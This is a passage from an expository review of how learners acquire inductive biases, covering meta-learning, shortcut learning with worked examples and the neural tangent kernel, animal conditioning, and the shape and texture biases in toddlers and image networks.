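"Simple" has to mean simple for the learner, though. A one-line program can compute parity, but parity is hard for a network to learn. This difficulty affects what a network represents. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues described earlier, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the network's activity than the hard one, which was the parity of four inputs. Even before training, a linear probe could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. Its share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, and grew most while the network was making its fastest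 progress on the hard one.

Training the hard feature first narrows the gap, so the order of learning accounts for part of it. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To compute "exactly one of X and Y is true", for example, a network can check whether at least one is true and exclude the case where both are, or it can detect "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. These methods produce different patterns of hidden activity, and a measure of the final answer alone misses much of the activity that went into computing it. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all activity that depended on the hard feature's four inputs, a large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. In a later discussion, they conclude that the two causes together explain most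 of the bias.

Seemingly incidental parts of the learner can change the result. Deeper networks had larger gaps, while width made little difference. Dropout switches off random units during training. A moderate amount slightly reversed the gap by the end of training with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. In pictures of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. Residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, though they also learned colour first. When each picture contained three objects and the network had to report relations between them, both kinds favoured colour and texture over shape. So the architecture had an effect, but its direction depended on the task.

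The training data also changed how much of the variance each feature took up. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the weaker representation of rare features to their being learned later, so frequency and simplicity both work partly through the order of learning. This supports the experience view, because an experimenter can set the order through the data without changing the learner. In transformers, features that had to appear early in the output also took up more of the variance than those that appeared late, and features with many possible values took up more than features with two.

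These results concern representations more than generalisation. The features were statistically independent and the network had to report both, so it could not rely on one and ignore the other. It also answered correctly on new inputs. The experiments therefore show that a learner's preferences can shape its internal activity even when they don't affect its answers, but not that those preferences decide how it treats cases that the data leave ambiguous.

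### When many learning rules fit the same data

The study by Cao and colleagues is some of the best evidence for the learner view, because it varied the learning rule while keeping the data fixed. With strong Hebbian learning, the network's hidden patterns lost the hierarchy of living things, as the previous section reported. Varying the feedback from the output to the hidden layer had a subtler effect. The network mastered the task and formed some hierarchy at every feedback setting, but its hidden patterns mainly separated animals from plants when feedback was strongly negative, and emphasised fine distinctions, such as that between oak and pine, when it was strongly positive.

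Negative feedback resembles predictive coding, the theory that higher brain areas cancel the activity they can predict in lower ones. With negative feedback, the network learned all but the finest distinctions at about the same time, whereas with gradient descent it learned them level by level, in distinct stages, as children seem to. Psychologists could in principle use such differences to narrow down which learning rules a brain might follow. So far, children's behaviour excludes only the extremes, because some rules with moderate Hebbian learning also reproduce it.

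### Biases from earlier experience

A supporter of the experience view can accept all this but reply, in line with the direct-fit argument, that evolution fitted the biases to the experience of earlier generations. Hernandez-Garcia, following the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, compares evolution to a "pre-trained model". By this comparison, training a network from random weights is more like simulating evolution than like teaching an adult a new concept. Claims that people learn from a handful of examples also become less impressive, because they leave out the examples from evolution, which are most of the total.

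The reply only moves the question back a step, because the no-free-lunch theorems apply to evolution as much as to a child. Past environments are a useful guide only if future ones resemble them in the right respects, and some procedure has to pick out those respects. Whatever selects a bias from experience must therefore have a bias of its own, although that bias could be much weaker and more general than the one it produces.

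Machine learning offers a way to study the process. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a network practises on many related tasks so that it will learn the next one faster. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the result as a learned prior. A prior is the probability that a Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. The learner then combines it with the fit to the data:

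P(h | d) ∝ P(h) · P(d | h)

where h is a hypothesis and d the data. Suppose the data are the strings *a*, *aa* and *aaa*. One hypothesis is the rule "any number of *a*'s", which produces these strings with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The other is a list of just the three strings, each with a probability of 1/3. The list fits better, by 1/27 to 1/64, or a factor of about 2.4. But if the rule has a shorter description and the prior makes it eight times as probable as the list, the rule wins by about 3.4 to 1. If each string turns up three times, the list's advantage in fit grows to about 13 and it overtakes the rule. The prior decides when data are scarce, and loses its influence as they accumulate.

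### Distilling a prior into a network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a network a prior of this kind. They began with a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as one or more copies of *AB*. The model's prior favours languages with short definitions. They sampled thousands of languages from this prior and used them as practice tasks for an LSTM.

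The practice used a method called MAML. For each language, MAML copies the network, trains the copy briefly on some strings and tests it on others. It then adjusts only the original network's starting weights, so that a new copy would do better after the same brief training. In the one-weight network from the first section, if the best weight for every task in a family were close to 3, MAML would move the starting weight from 1 to near 3, and a single small step would then be enough for any of the tasks.

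McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 languages left out of the practice set. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. Their network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and a week.

They then trained it on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, far more than the Bayesian model could handle. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among at each point. On the full data, the practised network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a reliable but tiny difference. For a small network with one thirty-second of the data, the scores were 51.2 with practice and 57.4 without. The practised network was also better at sentences with several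 nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". This fits the idea that a bias matters most where the data give little guidance, but the benefit did not shrink steadily with more data. Large networks gained most from fairly large amounts.

McCoy and Griffiths say explicitly that they use meta-learning as a tool, not as a theory of how people acquired their biases. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), which distils Bayesian models into networks and then tunes the networks on human behaviour, makes the same concession. The work therefore shows only that experience *can* install a strong bias in a general-purpose network, but that is enough to support the reply about evolution.

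### The dispute over what the network acquired

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, accept that the practice helps but deny that it transfers a preference for simplicity. They reasoned that if it did, practice on mostly complex languages should do harm, and practice on a single language should be disastrous, because the network would learn a prior that gives every other language zero probability. Instead, they found that practice sets weighted towards complex languages worked as well as sets weighted towards simple ones, and that one well-chosen language could help as much as 5,000 languages did.

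Goodale and colleagues' explanation is that practice helps when it forces the network to develop a mechanism that later tasks can reuse, such as a counter. The language *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on requires a learner to keep track of how many *a*'s it has seen, whereas *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* doesn't, even though the two have definitions of about the same length. When they replaced the LSTM with a similar design that can't count in this way, the benefit disappeared. Randomly reassigning the single practice language's symbols in every round made the data more varied, but the language still contained only one rule. The result fits neither view neatly, because the practice data mattered for the mechanism they led the network to build rather than for their statistics as a prior, and they helped only in an architecture that could build it.

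*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "prior". A prior is a distribution over hypotheses, and it stays in the calculation throughout learning. MAML supplies a single starting point and leaves the loss unchanged, so with enough training the loss will determine where the network ends up. A true Bayesian learner, by contrast, would learn nothing more from repeated passes through the same strings.

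They tested this by training one of McCoy and Griffiths's published networks for about 55 passes over 10 or 100 strings, whereas the original procedure had stopped after 6 to 15 passes. The error on the training strings kept falling while the error on a million test strings rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training. They also criticise the original score because it considers only the 25 most frequent strings in a language. Many of those are in the training data, so a network can do well by memorising them. On the language that begins *ab*, *aabb*, a network with a perfect score still made errors on strings with more than 38 *a*'s, while the Bayesian model had learned the rule for any length.

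One possible defence is that stopping early acts as a prior, because it favours solutions close to the starting weights. An earlier proof connects MAML with Bayesian inference in this way. Well and colleagues reply that the proof covers linear regression under assumptions that don't hold here, and that nothing guarantees the resulting prior is the one McCoy and Griffiths wanted to install.

The criticism of the Bayesian interpretation seems right, but the reply about earlier experience still largely holds. Favourable starting weights combined with short training still amount to an inductive bias, and Well and colleagues accept that MAML may be an effective way to choose starting weights. Their network also coped with a string of 38 *a*'s after seeing none with more than 16, so it had learned more than a list of strings. They show that further training can wear the bias away, and that the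 bias differs from the prior that produced the practice tasks.

Tenenbaum and McCoy have since looked at how such a starting point makes learning fast. In one family of tasks, the sequences alternate between two numbers, such as 5 42 5 42. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transformer with random starting weights scored 0.06 after five updates, while one that started from MAML weights scored 1.00 after a single update on 100 examples. The trained weights could also be combined by adding and subtracting them. Adding the weights for the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 6) and subtracting those for (2, 5) gave a network that produced the sequence for (1, 6) without being trained to. This failed when the networks came from different MAML starting points, so each starting point had organised the learning in its own way. Tenenbaum and McCoy have not yet shown that this organisation causes the fast learning.

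They also trained transformers and LSTMs in the ordinary way on the same data that MAML had used. Those networks could not learn a new task quickly, scoring below 0.1 in every case. Since the data were the same, the training procedure determined whether the network acquired a useful bias.

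## Why networks take shortcuts

A network can take a shortcut only if its training data contain a correlation that doesn't hold in general. The network must also favour the shortcut over the feature its designers wanted it to use, usually called the core feature. Researchers disagree about whether the correlation or the network's preference contributes more.

### Cows, X-rays and the word "not"

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many failures of this kind. Networks that recognise cows in pastures can fail when a cow stands on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" in training. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's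 pneumonia rate. The language model BERT scored above chance at picking the correct line of argument, partly by detecting the word "not", but fell to chance when researchers removed such cues from the dataset.

All these rules pass the usual test on held-out data, which is part of how Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut. They also argue that larger datasets rarely help, because the correlations are often natural. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so collecting more photographs doesn't remove the correlation.

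Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to both the data and the way a network combines features. They trained a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations instead of the shapes. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same detectors all over a picture, but convolutional networks take others, such as relying on texture in photographs.

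### A worked example

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 equally often, and the core feature equals y. The shortcut has size 3 and agrees in sign with y in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, the conflict cases, it has the opposite sign. The core feature is more predictive, but the shortcut is more available because it is larger. A linear model outputs

f = w_c · core + w_s · shortcut

and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the average of (y − f) times that weight's input. Since f is 0 at first, this average is 1 for the core feature and 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight then multiplies an input of size 3, so the shortcut contributes 8.1 to the output for every 1 from the core feature. In conflict cases the two contributions have opposite signs, and the model gives the wrong answer.

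The table shows what happens if each step changes the weights by 0.05 times these averages. All the outputs are for y = +1, so a positive output is correct.

| Step | From the core feature | From the shortcut | Output, ordinary case | Output, conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.93 | −0.61 |
| 65 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
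| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

By step 10 the average squared error has fallen from 1 to 0.13, but the model still gets every conflict case wrong. It first gets them right at step 65. Training eventually reduces the shortcut weight to 0, because the error is zero only when the core weight is 1 and the shortcut weight is 0. If the shortcut had size 1 instead of 3, its contribution at the first step would be only 0.9 times that of the core feature, and the model would get the conflict cases right from the start.

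### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel explains why the conflict cases take so long, and it also applies to larger networks. For two inputs x and x′, it measures how much a small training step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the output at x with respect to every weight. In a linear model, these slopes are the input's features. An ordinary positive case has the features (1, 3) and a positive conflict case has (1, −3), so their kernel value is 1 − 9 = −8, and raising the output for one lowers it for the other. The same conflict case has a kernel value of +8 with an ordinary negative case, (−1, −3), so training that lowers the output for ordinary negatives lowers its output too, towards the wrong answer.

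The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs over the data, equivalent to a matrix's eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue λ. With squared error, the part of the error that follows an eigenfunction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. The worked example has two eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 9.83 and 0.17. Up to a scaling factor, the leading one is 3.2 on ordinary positives and −2.6 on positive conflict cases, so it mostly follows the shortcut. The other is 0.08 on ordinary positives and 1.8 on positive conflict cases, so it mainly corrects the conflict cases. The model learns this correction about 56 times more slowly than the leading pattern. The same calculation works for very wide networks, even nonlinear ones, because their kernel barely changes during training. For ordinary networks it is an approximation.

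*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to analyse data that fall into clusters, most of which share a misleading attribute. It proves that in a linear network, directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. A feature can therefore be easy to learn because it is common, as well as because it is large.

Lim and colleagues also examined nonlinear networks trained on images. In Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the birds appear against their usual background of water or land, the leading eigenfunctions depended mostly on the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the network had to sort by hair colour, the eigenfunctions depended more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair. In the residual network ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut matched the leading eigenfunctions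 better than the true labels did. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes the match less surprising.

### Shortcuts that survive long training

In the worked example, every case of a given kind is identical. Real examples vary, and Lim and colleagues show that this variation can preserve a shortcut even after training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, a cluster's influence on the output of a linear network fully trained on squared error is

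influence = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with m = 1 and shares of 95% and 5%. When v is 0.01, their influences are 0.99 and 0.83. When v is 1, they are 0.49 and 0.05, so the common cluster has about ten times the influence of the rare one.

Noise in the core feature has a similar effect in the worked example. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the sign of the core feature still matches the label 97.7% of the time, more often than the sign of the shortcut does. Yet after full training the shortcut contributes more on average than the core feature (0.51 against 0.43), and the model gets about 64% of conflict cases wrong. A classifier that used the exact probabilities would get about 10% of them wrong.

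The choice of loss can also preserve a shortcut, even when the core feature has no noise. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples using log-loss, the standard loss for classification. The data had a core feature that always predicted the label, a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The model got every training example right. But even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

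Log-loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so a linear model's weights never settle. Their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that put every training example at least a fixed distance on the correct side. A weight of 0.1 on a feature of size 10 adds as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so relying on the shortcut keeps the weights small. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 of the training examples, but the model can fit these individually using the noise features. This doesn't help with new examples where the shortcut is wrong, and the model got only about 30% of those right.

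Puli and colleagues conclude that the learner is at fault, because the shortcut adds no information beyond the core feature. Least squares on the same data would use the core feature alone. They also designed losses that favour equal margins for all examples, which reduced shortcut learning in several vision and language tasks. Lim and colleagues reply that the preference for large margins can't be the only cause. As one of the equal-margin losses is strengthened, its solution approaches the least-squares solution, which still favours common clusters when the data vary. The two results are compatible because the guarantee Puli and colleagues prove requires an exact core feature.

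### Predictivity and availability in nonlinear networks

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets in which they could vary predictivity and availability separately. For each label y they drew a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c from bell curves centred on yμ_s and yμ_c, each with a variance of 1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its value has the same sign as y, which depends only on μ. For example, a μ of 1.28 gives 90% and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. They then placed the two values in an input of 100 numbers:

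x = α_s z_s u_s + α_c z_c u_c

where u_s and u_c are random directions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input, and so more available, without making it any more predictive. In other experiments, they made a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

Since neither feature is perfect, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent. At predictivities of 85% and 90%, and with the covariance of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues chose, it would give the core value about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut value. They therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance. To measure reliance, they tested each classifier on an even grid of 900 combinations of the two values. As long as the answers match each feature's sign at least half the time, their measure amounts to

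reliance = 2 × (share of answers matching the shortcut − share matching the core feature)

This is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature.

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If that feature was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with depth. Linear models had little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, was enough to create it. The bias also appeared with images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle when the circle was larger, even if its colour was less predictive.

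Hermann and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel to compare very wide networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a linear network's sensitivity to each feature does not depend on the features' relative sizes. A ReLU network, by contrast, is biased towards the more available feature whenever α times μ is larger for that feature than for the other. At predictivities of 85% and 90%, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.24 times as large as the core feature for the network to favour it. The proof assumes tightly clustered data and approximates the kernel, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

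Linear models can still take shortcuts. The model in the worked example does so early in training, and Puli and colleagues' model did so permanently.

### Changing the data

Weakening the misleading correlation helps even if the learner stays the same. In the worked example, if the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of cases, it contributes 9 × (2p − 1) times as much as the core feature at the first step. That is 8.1 times as much at 95% agreement, 1.8 times at 60% and zero at 50%. The correlation doesn't have to disappear entirely, because the learner gets the conflict cases right from the first step if agreement is below about 56%.

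Hermann and colleagues made similar changes to Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% while varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy for birds on the wrong background fell far more than it would for an ideal classifier. The network did better on these birds when the experimenters enlarged them, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. These changes reduced the background's availability, so an engineer who can't break a correlation may still be able to make the shortcut harder to use.

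A common remedy is to balance the groups, where each group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as water birds on land. Researchers then report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. A network that used only the background could score 95% overall and zero on this measure. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that giving rare groups more weight, or discarding examples from common ones, matched the best specialised methods and trained faster.

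Discarding examples to balance the groups can remove most of the training data. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, according to *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), and about 240 of them show a bird on the wrong background. These 240 make up two of the four groups, so four equal groups could include at most about 480 images, a tenth of the data. But engineers needn't retrain the whole network on so few images. The same paper cites earlier work in which retraining only the last layer on balanced data was enough to improve worst-group accuracy. The earlier layers must therefore have already represented the core feature to some extent, even though the network's answers relied on the shortcut.

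Balancing requires someone to know what the shortcut is. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that information about groups matters more for choosing between trained models than for training them. Removing an obvious cue may also fail if other cues carry the same information. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned to favour men from past decisions. Removing applicants' names didn't solve the problem, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

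### Sentence templates in language models

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a shortcut based on grammar. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. They gave each domain (a subject area such as countries or genres) its own template, which was a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral, so a template predicted the domain only because the researchers had paired the two.

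The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual template but only 40% in a template from another domain. The one-billion-parameter version fell from 93% to 42%, so the larger model was no more robust. When key words were replaced with their opposites within a domain, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. With random words of the right parts of speech, it did so only 13% of the time, so the template alone was usually not enough to produce that answer.

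Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't fine-tuned. When they replaced words in sentiment classification prompts with synonyms, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 69% in templates they counted as familiar and 36% in others. This is weaker evidence, because they couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on that dataset. They also counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, which would produce a gap even if the prompts differed only in difficulty. They did not test reasoning models. They recommend more varied sentence structures within each domain, which is another way of breaking a correlation.

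### Overshadowing and blocking in animals

Animals also learn more about some cues than about others that are equally informative. If a tone and a flash always occur together before a shock, an animal often learns to respond mainly to one of them. *Classical Conditioning* recounts that Pavlov attributed this effect, called overshadowing, to differences in the cues' salience. Salience resembles availability, but *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) stresses that it changes with experience. Cues that reliably precede important events later attract more attention, as if they had become physically more intense.

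The best-known model of conditioning is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which *How common is a common error term?* gives as

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and the outcome, ΔV is its change on one trial, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. λ is the strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. This rule is essentially gradient descent on squared error in a linear network, with a separate learning rate for each cue. If the tone's α is three times the flash's and λ is 1, the tone ends up with a strength of 0.75 and the flash with 0.25. The error is then zero and learning stops. A network trained without conflict cases would also stop learning while still using the shortcut. In the worked example, the 5% of conflict cases keep the error above zero until the network no longer uses the shortcut.

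The model doesn't fully explain overshadowing. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that extended training reduced it in an experiment that measured how much a cue suppressed animals' licking, whereas the model predicts no further change once the error is zero.

Blocking occurs when earlier learning about one cue reduces learning about a second cue presented with it. Kamin trained animals to expect a shock after a noise, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. These animals later responded only weakly to the light, while animals without the earlier training responded strongly. According to the Rescorla–Wagner model, the noise already predicted the shock, so almost no error remained to drive learning about the light. A network that predicts well from a shortcut likewise has little error left to drive learning about the core feature. Psychologists have also reported blocking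 in people. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes a task in which participants first learn that apples cause an allergic reaction, and then see apples paired with a second cue before the same reaction.

Blocking is well known, but it may be less reliable than its reputation implies. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, by Maes, Boddez and colleagues, reports 15 experiments with rodents that failed to produce it reliably, including an exact replication of a successful study. Soto objected that theory predicts blocking only when the two cues involve different senses, but 10 of the 15 experiments used the same sense for both. Maes and colleagues defended their results in a reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022)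 also attributes the failures to the experiments' methods, including the salience of the cues and the reliance on a single control procedure. If blocking depends on such details, it gives only limited support for the idea that animals and networks take shortcuts for the same reason.

### Surface learning in pupils

Education researchers use the term surface learning for strategies such as memorising a chapter without understanding it. Geirhos and colleagues cite findings that surface learning improves scores on typical multiple-choice exams but tends to fail on essay questions. A pupil who memorises the number of Hannibal's elephants may therefore get a better mark on a multiple-choice exam than one who understands his campaign. Setting essays discourages surface learning, because pupils who know what an exam will require can change how they study. Giving a network a harder test after training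 exposes a shortcut but doesn't remove it. To remove it, engineers have to change the training data or how the network learns from them.

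## Shape and texture in children and networks

Young children tend to assume that objects with the same name have the same shape, while image networks are often said to rely on texture. Experimenters have shifted both preferences by changing what the learner sees. This is good evidence that experience shapes these preferences, although much of the evidence about networks comes from a test that probably exaggerates their reliance on texture.

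### How toddlers learn to attend to shape

Landau, Smith and Jones described children's preference for shape, now known as the shape bias, in 1988. They showed preschool children a roughly U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". The children extended the name to other objects of that shape, even when the material was very different. But if an object has eyes, children also attend to other properties, such as texture. They attend to shape less consistently when they only have to judge which objects are alike and hear no name. Early studies may have overstated the bias, because preschoolers who have seen what an object is for sometimes extend its name by function.

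Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, proposed that children learn the shape bias from nouns themselves. Most of the first 300 nouns children learn each refer to things that adults judge to be similar in shape. A child who learns that balls are shaped alike, and that cups are too, could conclude that things with the same name generally have the same shape, and apply this to new names.

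To test the idea, they recruited 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to reliably extend a name to other objects of the same shape. Eight came in once a week for seven weeks to play with four pairs of objects called wifs, zups, daxes and lugs. The objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and material. The experimenter named each object at least ten times per session, and also brought out an object of a different shape and said, for example, that it was not a wif. Each pair got five minutes a week, so the training took less than two and a half hours in total. The other eight children had no training.

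In the tests, a child saw a named object and had to find another with the same name among three new objects, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. A second experiment, with 24 children, added a group that played with the same objects but never heard names for them, and a group that learned names for categories based on colour or texture. The table shows how often the children chose the object with the same shape. Choosing at random would give 33%.

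| Training | Trained categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: names for shapes | 88% | 70% |
| Experiment 1: no training | 36% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: names for shapes | 66% | 65% |
| Experiment 2: same objects, no names | 62% | 32% |
| Experiment 2: names for colours and textures | 67% chose by the trained property | 34% |

The children who played with the objects without hearing names for them had learned to attend to those objects' shapes, but they did not extend new names by shape. They therefore needed to hear names that correlated with shape, as well as see categories based on shape.

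The training also seemed to affect vocabulary outside the laboratory. Over eight weeks of the first experiment, parents reported an average of 41.4 new object names for the trained children and 13.8 for the others, with no difference in other kinds of words. In the second experiment, vocabulary growth sped up only in the group that learned names for shapes. This makes it less likely that the effect came from parents naming more things at home, because parents in the colour and texture group had watched just as much naming.

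These effects are large for only four invented words, and each group had only eight children. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their categories followed shape more strictly than real nouns do. They also leave open whether children must perceive shape as a separate property before they can learn to attend to it.

### The same bias in small networks

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, gave networks a version of the toddlers' training. In the simplest case, each object was a string of 60 binary digits, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture, and the network had one hidden layer of 30 units. Objects were named by shape, while colour and texture varied at random. They then tested the network with an object whose shape, colour and texture were all unfamiliar, and checked which of three possible matches produced hidden-layer activity most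 similar to that object's.

Before training, the network matched by shape in 35% of trials, close to chance. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it did so in 80%. The preference it learned from those 12 examples also applied to shapes that were not in the training data. A small convolutional network trained on pictures of coloured polygons needed more data. Using 48 pictures in each case, it reached 75% with six examples of each of eight categories and 70% with twelve examples of each of four.

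The same network developed a colour bias when objects were named by colour, so the data determined which feature it preferred. Colour was easier to learn than shape, and three examples of each of two categories were enough. A single pixel can identify an object's colour, whereas its shape depends on many pixels together. The network's structure also affected the preference. When texture was part of the ordinary colour image, networks with random weights already preferred shape, and Feinman and Lake had to put texture in a separate channel to remove this initial preference.

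They also looked for the link with vocabulary. An earlier study followed eight toddlers and found that those whose attention to shape increased most also learned the most nouns of the relevant kind (r = 0.81). Across 20 networks trained to name shapes, colours and textures in roughly the proportions of children's early vocabulary, the corresponding correlation was 0.76. However, the networks' "nouns" were all names for shapes, so any progress in recognising shapes would probably raise both measures, even if the bias did nothing to speed up later learning. This makes the result weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiment by Smith and colleagues, who changed children's training and then saw their vocabulary change.

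### The cue-conflict test

ImageNet contains about 1,200 labelled photographs in each of 1,000 categories. Ritter and colleagues found that a network trained on it matched objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time. Large image networks therefore seemed to share children's bias towards shape, although the test did not compare shape with texture.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape against texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They had first checked that four standard networks recognised all the original pictures. People and networks then sorted the new images into 16 familiar categories, and the score was

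shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which leaves out answers that match neither. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17% and 43%. The score shares its name with the children's bias but measures something different, because nobody has to extend a new word.

Texture may be enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The patch-based network's accuracy was only 10% on this new dataset. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81% and was more robust than the standard network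 to almost every kind of image distortion except blur. Since the architecture was the same, the training pictures must have caused the change.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

Networks might still find texture easier to learn and use shape only when texture is useless. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested this by training networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with labels that followed one or the other. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small ones, where the two tasks differ only in scale. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their preference for texture seemed to come from training on ImageNet.

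One cause was random cropping, a routine step in that training. A crop can cover as little as 8% of a picture. A small piece of a dog shows its fur but not its outline, so cropping makes shape less predictive while leaving most of the texture. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then went back to random crops and altered some of the training pictures in ways that resemble natural variation in what people see. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above.

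| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| With blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| With noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With more of the pictures altered | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| With three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The preference for shape came at a cost of 5.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is a useful cue.

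Changes to the learner had smaller effects. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use to relate parts of the input, left the shape bias about the same (20.2% compared with 23.2%). Training a network to detect how far a picture had been rotated, instead of to name the object, raised the bias from 21.9% to 32.3%. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of a picture, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's gain.

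Networks that classify images by texture still represent shape. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, a linear probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, where chance is 6.25%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. In both networks, shape was harder to decode from the layers that followed. Training on ImageNet therefore seems to affect which features a network uses to classify images more than which features it represents.

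### Whether the test exaggerates the texture bias

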